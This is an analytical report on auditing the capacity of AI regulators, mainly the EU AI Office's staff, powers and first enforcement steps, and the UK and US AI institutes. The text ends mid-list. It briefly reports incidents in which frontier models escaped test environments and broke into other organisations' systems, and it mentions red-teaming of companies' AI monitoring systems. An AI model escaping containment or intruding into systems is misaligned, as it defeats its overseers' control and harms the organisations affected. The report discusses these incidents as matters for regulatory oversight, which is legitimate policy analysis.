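# Auditing whether AI regulators can adapt and respond

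## What there is to audit: structures and abilities

A capacity audit is a structured assessment, against stated criteria, of whether an organisation can do its job. An audit office, peer organisations, outside researchers or the organisation itself can carry one out. The public bodies that oversee frontier AI are among the newer candidates for such an audit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and evaluates AI models.

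A parliament that funds an AI regulator will want to know whether it can cope with next year's models. Auditors can examine the regulator's formal structure, which includes its mandate, legal powers, budget, posts and procedures, or its adaptive capacity, which is what it can do when conditions change. The choice matters because a regulator can be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, it may hold the power to revise a rule for years without using it.

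Adaptive capacity, as used here, has three parts. Foresight is the ability to identify a coming change early enough to prepare for it, and one sign of it is a dated forecast of a development that later occurred. Adaptability is the ability to change one's own rules, methods, staffing or priorities when evidence changes. Its sign is a rule or test method that the body has revised, with dates for both the evidence and the revision. Responsiveness is the ability to act on a particular event in time for the action to matter. Auditors can gauge it by the response interval, such as the number of days between the first public report of an incident and the first official action. Management scholars study a similar set of abilities in companies under the name "dynamic capabilities". These signs are indicators, meaning observable facts that stand for something nobody can observe directly, and they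 can mislead because, for example, a body that publishes twenty forecasts a year may get one right by luck.

### The case for auditing structure

Structure is convenient to audit. Two people who read the same statute and staffing table should reach the same answers, and they can ask the same questions about several countries with little extra work. A legislature can't give a regulator foresight by a vote, but it can act on findings about structure by voting for money, powers and posts, such as the staff numbers of the AI Office.

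Few scholars would defend a count of posts and powers as a full account of a regulator. The political scientist Fukuyama comes closest to a principled defence in *What Is Governance?* (2013), which defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, and compares four ways of measuring it. Procedural measures are based on Max Weber's description of modern bureaucracy, including its clear hierarchy and recruitment by technical qualification. Capacity measures cover resources, often the share of national income that a state collects in tax, and officials' education and professional standing. Output measures cover results such as literacy or public health. Autonomy measures cover how many instructions politicians give an agency and how detailed those instructions are.

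Fukuyama rejects judging governments by their outputs. Pupils' results depend far more on family and friends than on what a government puts into schools, so a good ministry in a hard environment looks bad. Services are also hard to measure. The time a case takes to reach trial, for example, doesn't show the quality of justice. And police can cut street crime by means that most citizens would not accept. Fukuyama instead looks at capacity and autonomy, and considers them together. Detailed rules hold back a skilled agency, which needs room to experiment, but incompetent or self-dealing appointees do damage when given the same room. An auditor therefore learns little from the fact that an AI regulator has wide discretion without also knowing whether its staff are competent and honest.

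Much of what remains after this sorting is structure, such as officials' qualifications, the balance of political and career posts, and the number of mandates. Fukuyama likes such facts partly because they do not rest on expert surveys, in which two experts may mean different things by the same answer. But the same paper also gives good reasons to doubt how useful these facts are. Selecting officials on merit does not guarantee that they will update their skills as technology changes, and a state in north-east Brazil achieved very good results despite being poor and under-resourced.

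The journal *Governance* published Fukuyama's argument with a set of mostly critical replies. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), a common complaint was that he concentrates on governments and ignores governance by private actors. This complaint has some force for AI. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that the US institute had so far mostly evaluated models in partnership with the companies that make them. Such a body's abilities depend partly on the companies' consent, which an inventory of its posts and budget would not reveal.

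### The case for auditing abilities

The opposing argument starts from how quickly AI rules become outdated. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). Caputo pointed out in early 2025 that developers were beginning to improve capabilities in another way, with "reasoning" models that do more of their computing while they work on an answer. A threshold for training compute can miss those gains unless regulators interpret its wording very broadly. A 2023 US executive order used a similar threshold, ten times higher, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

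The EU has a formal remedy, because the Act obliges the Commission to keep the criteria in line with the technology. An auditor of structure would record that this power to update exists, while an auditor of abilities would ask when the Commission last used it and how long after the evidence had changed.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators should be able to act early and at scale, and should keep revising their methods as information comes in. AI systems increasingly connect to one another and to infrastructure, so a small fault can spread, and by the time anyone properly understands a new capability it may be too late to intervene. The paper compares this with a pandemic, in which closing a border may work only if it is done early, while the evidence is still thin. It also lists the mechanisms for change in four sets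 of AI rules, two American, one Chinese and one European. None of the four specifies what information would trigger a revision. The paper does not treat this as necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. But without a written trigger, an auditor can tell whether a mechanism works only from the record of actual revisions.

The OECD's *Regulating for the future* reaches a similar position by looking at regulatory practice in general. Regulators have often had a "regulate-and-forget" mindset, and member countries still lag in evaluating rules after adopting them. The OECD recommends horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and more iterative policymaking. Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) goes further and treats governance itself as an "anticipatory steering capacity",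 but the paper is conceptual and does not test the idea.

Evidence on how regulators keep up is thinner, and it supports both camps. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study from George Washington University, compares American regulators of gene therapy with those of connected and autonomous vehicles. Agencies built expertise partly outside their own organizations, by using their resources to help others absorb and apply new knowledge. A headcount would miss most of that. Structure also mattered. Gene editing fitted the Food and Drug Administration's existing procedure for investigational drugs, but autonomous driving fitted existing rules badly, because a federal agency sets vehicle safety standards while the states license drivers, and an autonomous vehicle is also the driver. Foresight within one agency does not fix this legal split in authority.

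### Form without function

Structure is most misleading when a body has built it for show. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) calls this isomorphic mimicry, a term from the sociology of organisations. An organisation copies the outward form of a working agency elsewhere without the function, and the copy is enough to keep it legitimate.

The examples come from development policy. In 1996 researchers found 48 per cent of teachers absent from rural schools in the Indian states they surveyed. The government responded in 2001 with a national programme, and budgets, buildings, teacher training and enrolment all grew. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 per cent. In the Solomon Islands an international mission paid for a state-of-the-art courthouse, which the courts used twice in its first year while a backlog of 800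 cases kept growing. Mozambique is the most useful example for an auditor because a single assessment measured both formal change and what officials did in practice. On this standard assessment of public financial management, the country averaged a B on indicators of formal change and a C on indicators of practice.

One letter grade is a modest gap, and Pritchett and colleagues picked cases they knew well, all in states with far less administrative capability than the European Commission or the British civil service. The incentive to imitate may apply to those institutions better than the cases do. An organisation can gain legitimacy through results or by resembling a model that outsiders admire, and when outsiders reward resemblance, its managers have good reason to pursue it. In a later chapter, *Looking like a state*, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock say that "looks like" then substitutes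 for "does". An audit that gives marks for having a foresight unit would add to this incentive. Auditing abilities does not automatically solve the problem, since a horizon-scanning team whose reports nobody reads is also mimicry.

### Whose abilities

Auditors who want to look at abilities still have to decide whose. Xun Wu, M. Ramesh and Michael Howlett, three scholars of public policy, proposed a grid for this in 2015. They separate analytical skills (understanding a problem and the likely effects of a policy), operational skills (putting people and money to work) and political skills (winning and keeping the support that action needs). They then look for each of these in individual officials, in the organisation and in the wider system, which makes nine cells. For an AI regulator, the cells might hold questions like these:

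| | Analytical | Operational | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Can staff find the weak points in a model evaluation? | Can managers finish a test before a model's release date? | Does the director know whom to persuade before acting? |
| Organisation | Do teams share what their testers learn? | Can managers move people to a new risk within weeks? | Do developers and ministers act on the body's warnings? |
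| System | Do universities and other agencies supply usable evidence? | Can other regulators follow up the findings? | Will parliament back an unpopular intervention? |

The grid helps auditors avoid treating a few excellent hires as proof of a capable regulator. When the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed UK regulators about their readiness for AI, the regulators reported gaps in their systems, organisations and staff. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the organisational gaps stood out: the regulators doubted that they could take in knowledge about AI and spread it internally, and largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. These are self-reports, and a regulator that hopes for more money has a reason to report gaps. The grid lets auditors choose what to measure in each cell. *Mapping scientific research on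 policy capacity*, a literature review, found that scholars define and measure capacity inconsistently, so two teams could use the same nine cells and measure different things.

### Why results do not settle it

Checking only results would be simpler than auditing structure and abilities. *Listening · Learning · Leading* (Coglianese, 2015), a framework for judging regulators, sets out the causal chain that such a check relies on. A regulator's organisation supports its activities, such as writing rules and inspecting firms. These activities should change how firms behave, and the changed behaviour should lead to outcomes, such as cleaner air and then fewer cases of asthma. Auditors can measure any link in this chain. Activities are the easiest to count but the furthest from the outcomes the public cares about. Behaviour is closer, but even full compliance with a badly aimed rule achieves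 little. Passengers show identification at airport security, for example, but a would-be terrorist can obtain a false card.

When catastrophes are rare, outcomes reveal very little about how good a regulator is. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent under a good regulator and 5 per cent under a poor one. The chance of five years without a disaster is then 95 per cent under the good regulator and 77 per cent under the poor one. Auditors who began with even odds would finish at about 55 to 45, and they would need about 56 years without a disaster to reach odds of ten to one. A disaster would tell them more, but it would come too late to help and would still be ambiguous evidence. As Coglianese stresses, a regulator shares control of risk with the firms it regulates, so it can rate very highly on many measures and still see its industry suffer the disaster it was supposed to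 prevent.

In the meantime auditors can examine conduct. Coglianese's cautionary example is the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. Investigators found that unannounced inspections had fallen sharply and that the agency had gone a decade without analysing critical safety data. Despite evidence of problems with blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency, it had never updated its rules to require independent testing of them. An auditor could have found each of these facts before the explosion, although the investigators had the advantage of knowing where to look.

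### Four tests for an audit method

Coglianese asks that measures of a regulator be relevant, reliable and realistic. For comparing whole methods of audit, four more pointed tests are useful.

1. Can two auditors agree? If two competent teams grade the same body differently, the grade is partly a fact about the team. Counts of posts and powers do well here. Judgements of foresight or leadership need written criteria and dated evidence to come anywhere near.

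2. Does the score predict performance? This is predictive validity, the degree to which an audit score forecasts later performance. Plausible ratings can lack it. Coglianese cites studies in which ratings of corporate governance did not track firms' financial results well, and recalls the favourable credit ratings that Lehman Brothers enjoyed before the crisis of 2008. Checking it takes a score from before an event and a record of what the body then did.

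3. Can the body game it? A strategy document is cheap to produce. A record of revised rules costs more to fake, but once auditors start to count revisions, a regulator can revise trivial rules to raise the number.

4. Can the body learn from it what to fix? A single overall grade is weak here. Fukuyama's example is India, where the agency that auctions radio spectrum needs much stricter rules and Hyderabad's water authority needs relief from conflicting political orders. One grade for the country's discretion would hide both problems, and a reform based on it would make one of the two agencies worse.

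## The EU AI Office: counting staff, money and powers

The AI Office is a natural place to start an audit of structure because no other public body has such strong legal powers over frontier AI. Published figures for its staff in 2026 range from about 35 to about 165, mostly because of differences in what is counted.

### The powers, step by step

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could only ask providers to cooperate until its powers to compel them began on 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce many of the Act's other rules. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose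 models, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026).

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a series of escalating powers. The Office might use them if, for example, it suspected that a developer had barely tested whether its new model could break into computer networks.

1. Under Article 91 the Office asks for documents, such as the developer's test reports. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.
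2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can demand access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) and can ask for source code. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also trigger an evaluation.
3. If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the developer to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
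4. Article 101 lets the Commission fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion.

The fine for ignoring an information request can reach 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, because Article 101 lists failure to answer a request among the grounds for the full fine. A legal note on Mondaq gives these figures, but Christoph puts the ceiling at 1 per cent or €7.5 million. Mondaq connects the lower figures to Article 99(5), which concerns companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems.

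The Office therefore has nearly every legal power a regulator of frontier AI might want, up to removing a model from a very large market. An auditor assessing its structure would rate it highly. But these articles mostly describe what the Office may do, and none sets a deadline for it to act on what it learns.

### How many people

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the Act and wanted a much larger office, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, with only about 30 working on the AI Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). In September 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the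 EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. *Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) also gives 125 for late 2025.

The Office had grown to more than 140 staff by 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to figures given to Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still listed "more than 125" even after it was updated to mention a political agreement of 7 May 2026.

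Most of the Office's staff don't supervise frontier models. Four of its six units deal with matters such as robotics, innovation policy and AI in health. The other two, the regulation and compliance unit and the AI safety unit, enforce the Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that these two units had 71 staff in total when enforcement began. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, from late July 2026, reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, a policy specialist at the non-profit SaferAI said that about 35 people worked on enforcement, which is too low if it is meant to cover both units.

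| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Planned staff of the whole Office | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Whole Office | Voss |
| December 2024 | About 30 | Staff working on the AI Act | Voss |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
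| 2026, before August | Over 40 | AI safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates the most advanced models | The Next Web |
| Around 2 August 2026 | 71 | AI safety unit plus regulation and compliance unit | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Further posts in those two units | Politis |

The remaining gap, between "over 40" and 36 in the safety unit, is small and could be due to departures or to differences in how temporary staff were counted. More important for an auditor, the headline figure is about twice the number of people who enforce the Act and about four times the number who can examine a frontier model.

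The additions of summer 2026 are harder to pin down. On 31 July AP reported that the EU was expanding the Office with 38 additional people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis described about 40 contract posts that the Commission had advertised and expected to become available during 2027. These may well be the same posts, although AP's wording suggests people who were about to start work. *The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) gives a future total of about 165, which looks like the 40 posts added to the old figure of 125. Adding them to 140 instead gives 180. A careful audit would list posts and people separately, and would count a post as staff only once somebody had started work in it.

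The Commission's plans had grown by November 2025, when MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the Office wanted 53 more staff. Those posts came with more work. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It makes the Office responsible for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can also inspect the premises of those systems' providers and interview people there. If staff and duties grow together, a rising headcount is weak evidence that each duty gets more attention.

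### Money, pay and vacancies

The Office's budget is €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer took from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. That is less than half of what the UK's institute started with, but the comparison is weak because Transformer doesn't say what period the sum covers or whether it includes salaries.

The AI Office's recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed. That is decent pay by academic standards, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The Commission's pay scales leave little room to raise an offer for a particular candidate. Staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, during which some candidates accept other jobs. At least two people left the Office for the UK institute in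 2025.

The Office has still attracted some strong researchers, including people from Google, Oxford and the UK institute, and two rounds of hiring in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. A headcount doesn't distinguish these recruits from other staff, or show that most obstacles to hiring are outside the Office's control. The citizenship rule and the pay scales belong to the Commission as a whole, so an audit recommendation that the Office hire faster would be directed at the wrong people.

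Two senior vacancies show the problem better than the totals do. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that the Office had no head of its AI safety unit and no chief scientific adviser, who is supposed to help test and evaluate models. More than 100 days after the Office began, CFG complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that both posts were still empty. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but Transformer found both posts vacant in September 2025, after the duties for model providers had begun. The adviser's post would have appeared on an organisation chart from 2024, but the Commission named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to it only around the start of enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act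 rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### How many would be enough

In May 2026, five MEPs, including Voss, warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. People cite two figures for the resources it would need.

In 2024, Voss asked for more than 200 staff in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. Voss based the figure on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and wanted "the same ambition" for AI. Platforms and frontier models need different kinds of supervision, and the comparison, though politically effective, doesn't show that they need the same number of people.

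The other number comes from a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which recommends "at least 160 staff" by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph relays the recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. This figure is different from the total of about 160 that the whole Office would have reached with the hires it planned for 2025. Pour Demain's recommendation would more than double the 71 staff in the two enforcement units.

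A workload calculation at least makes its assumptions explicit. It multiplies the number of tasks by the hours each one takes, then divides by the hours one person can work in a year. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) provides some of the inputs by estimating the staff needed for each model or significant update within one to three years if the stakes are high. Judging all the evidence from evaluations and issuring recommendations would take 3 to 20 people for a month. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats probe a model over a long period, would take 10 to 100 people for a month. These are only 80 per cent confidence intervals, yet the top of the red-teaming range is ten times the bottom.

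For a starting case, assume:

- Ten developers each release three models or major updates a year, which makes 30 releases. Virkkunen has said that about ten companies have the most advanced models; the three releases are a guess.
- The Office judges the evidence on every release, at 8 person-months each.
- It red-teams five of the releases itself, at 30 person-months each.
- It handles 30 information requests a year, at one person-month each, also a guess.
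- A person-month is 140 hours, and one person has 1,400 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings.

The judging comes to 33,600 hours, the red-teaming to 21,000 and the requests to 4,200, for a total of 58,800. At 1,400 hours per person, that is 42 people. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | People needed |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
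| Judging a release takes 3 person-months | 27 |
| Judging a release takes 20 person-months | 78 |
| Red-teaming a release takes 10 person-months | 32 |
| Red-teaming a release takes 100 person-months | 77 |
| Each developer makes six releases a year | 66 |
| Each person has 1,200 working hours a year | 49 |
| The Office red-teams all 30 releases | 117 |

The starting answer happens to be close to the real size of the safety unit, but that is not reassuring, because the calculation leaves out writing guidance, investigating incidents, defending decisions in court and all the new duties from the Omnibus. It also spreads the work evenly over the year, although model releases can overlap and a single red-teaming exercise with 30 people would occupy almost the whole unit of 36 for a month.

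The largest jump in the table comes from how much testing the Office chooses to do itself. It needs dozens of people if it relies on tests by developers and their outside evaluators and checks a few of them, but well over a hundred if it tests every important release itself. Pour Demain's figure of 160 would fit an office that red-teamed all 30 releases at about 44 person-months each, which is within the published range, though Pour Demain may not have reasoned that way. Until the Commission says how much testing it intends to do itself, "understaffed" has no precise meaning, so an auditor should ask about that before counting posts.

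People outside the Office can also do some of the work. The Scientific Panel's experts can carry out evaluations, and the European Commission (2026) expects a separate EU capacity for testing models to be operational in 2027. American regulators of gene therapy and autonomous vehicles similarly built up expertise outside their own agencies. Such help reduces the number of testers the Office needs to employ, but it still needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

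### The first four months of enforcement

The Office used its first formal power quickly, sending its first information requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and could follow the Office's approach at first hand. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies. The later date probably comes from the publicity, since 29 August was a Saturday and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend.

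In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety and about 20 received requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, but that figure looks like the total for both groups. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

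The safety questions were fairly searching. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on Virkkunen's interview with the news site Euractiv, they covered how developers protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on conducting outside evaluations. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq.

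It is less clear how much force the requests had. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. A request by formal decision has more force. Mondaq, however, describes requests to model providers under Article 91 as legally binding, and dpa also reported that the companies had to answer. An auditor would want to read the letters, because if companies were free not to answer, counting the requests would overstate how much the Office had used its powers.

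On 6 November, 74 days after its first letters, the Office was still analysing the companies' replies when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture, so it asked how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. The questions were sensible, but admitting that it lacked an overall picture is uncomfortable for a regulator with a legal right to incident reports.

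By early December the Commission had announced no model evaluations under Article 92, no required measures under Article 93 and no fines on model providers. Its 2 December requests about "nudification" apps should be counted separately. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that they went to app stores and platforms under the Digital Services Act. The new ban on such apps does, however, give the AI Office more to enforce.

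A count of formal actions can miss compliance work that the Commission does through dialogue. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not sufficient. It also says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The pattern of requests fits this account. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

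Trying meetings before fines is a reasonable way to regulate. A developer that fixes a weak test after a meeting has made the change a fine would have been meant to force, and made it sooner. The Commission's record with online platforms also suggests that fines take time. It opened its first formal proceedings within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in August 2023, but those early cases produced no fines in the first year. Four months without a fine is therefore almost no evidence of how well the AI Office is working.

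The dialogues leave hardly any public trace, so outsiders can't tell whether they are productive. When dialogue was the only tool the Office had, it struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. An auditor with access to the files could settle much of this by looking for dated changes, such as a test that a developer added or a release that it delayed after the Office raised a concern. Without such changes, "dialogue first" would be hard to distinguish from not using the powers.

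Christoph proposed a test in May 2026. If, around the start of that August, the Office sent requests to everyone who had signed the Code of Practice (the voluntary code through which developers can show compliance), it would establish routine supervision. If it waited for a particular failure, it would look reactive. The result was somewhere in between. The requests were early and broad, but they did not go to every signatory, and they followed a July in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The copyright questions look like routine work the Office would have done anyway. Only internal drafts from before July could show whether the Office had already planned the safety questions or was reacting to those disclosures.

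### The audits that the law requires

The Act provides for an audit of the Office in paragraph 5 of *Article 112*. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must evaluate how the Office functions, whether it has sufficient powers and competences, and whether it needs an upgrade and more resources. The Commission then reports to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

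The Commission will therefore be evaluating a part of itself. That could bias the result in either direction, since officials have reason to defend their record but also to report a shortage when asked whether the Office needs more resources. The Act requires a methodology for assessing the risks of AI systems but not for judging how the Office functions. Paragraph 5 is mostly about structure. Two further reviews will cover enforcement more widely. The first, due by August 2029, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency, and the second is due by August 2031.

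The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, would be more independent. Its 2024 special report on AI examined how the Commission had coordinated and funded AI development. The report is a precedent for outside scrutiny of the Commission's AI policy, but it came out before the Office had started work, so it does not assess the Office as an enforcer.

Article 70(6), as adopted in 2024, separately requires each member state to report to the Commission on its national authorities' money and staff and assess whether they are adequate. The first reports were due by 2 August 2025, with further ones due every two years. The Commission passes them to a board of national representatives for discussion. Article 112 also requires the Commission to pay specific attention to these resources in its 2028 reporting.

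The first deadline fell on the same day as the deadline for naming the authorities, which most governments missed, so many states owed a report on the staff of bodies they had not yet officially designated. In March 2026 Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. Króliński (2026), in *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, counted nine countries that had officially designated their authorities and ten more that were in the process.

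Króliński's account of Poland also shows that such a report, if it gave only money and headcount, could miss whether a regulator has its own office or is housed in a ministry. Poland planned a single new regulator with its own independent office. After the finance ministry objected to the cost, the draft law of February 2026 moved the regulator's staff and budget into the Ministry of Digital Affairs, whose policy area the regulator is supposed to oversee independently.

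## The UK and US AI institutes: expertise without power to compel

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the AI Office. Their staff are skilled and often test models before release, but neither body can order a company to hand over a document or change a model.

### Money, people and freedom to hire

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million per financial year, priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers. Transformer reported that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, including about 90 technical staff. By mid-2026, the institute counted more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026)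 gives a total of roughly 100 employees, which probably excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams.

The UK institute's technical staff alone is nearly three times the size of the AI Office's safety unit, partly because the institute has more freedom to hire. The British government deliberately spared it much of the usual bureaucracy. Unlike the AI Office, it can pay more than typical civil service posts do and consider people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

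CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years. That brings this year's total to about $15 million, and the British institute has almost six times as much. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* counts only the $10 million and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

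CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. That would give CAISI at most about 80 people if the comparison is with all 250 British staff, or about 30 if it is with only the 100 technical staff. People in Washington widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in the city, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

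### Access by agreement

A company that wants to cooperate signs a partnership or memorandum, lets the institute test a model before release, and receives the findings. It then decides for itself what to fix and whether to delay the release. In return for access, it gets expert testing by people with links to the security services, which would presumably be hard to buy.

The UK's AI Security Institute has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. Its access sometimes goes well beyond finished products. It examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, and by July 2026 it was also attacking AI companies' internal monitoring systems to find weak points.

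CAISI's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five companies. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified settings and by experts from other agencies. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

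By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. The British institute's account of its resources gives no equivalent figure. An auditor would learn little from either count, because one model can go through several evaluations. A more useful figure would be the share of important releases that each body tested early enough for the developer to act on the results.

Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download and run them, so the institutes don't need the developer's consent to test them. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

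### What a formal audit would record

An auditor who looked only at formal structure might fill in a form like this one:

| Item | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
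| Staff | About 250 (August 2025) | About 80 at most |
| Head | Interim director | Acting director since July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Both bodies would score badly on law and leadership, and their scores would differ mainly on money and people. The form leaves out what companies do with the findings. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is decent evidence that the developers took the British institute's work seriously, although it doesn't show that they fixed the vulnerabilities.

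The form also leaves out the British institute's connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its findings reach officials who can act on them. CAISI appears to have had much less influence. It tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them, but the results seem to have had little effect on that decision.

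The formal audit's funding row would still have ranked the two institutes in the right order, and its first row, on legal basis, turned out to matter a great deal in the United States.

### How quickly a mission can change

The Trump administration gave CAISI its present mission in 2025, when it took "safety" out of the name. The body became industry's main contact in government for testing and voluntary standards. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also told it to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. About a year later, according to the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026), CAISI was reported to have stopped publishing findings on that very subject. Other changes in 2026 came faster:

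- In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days.
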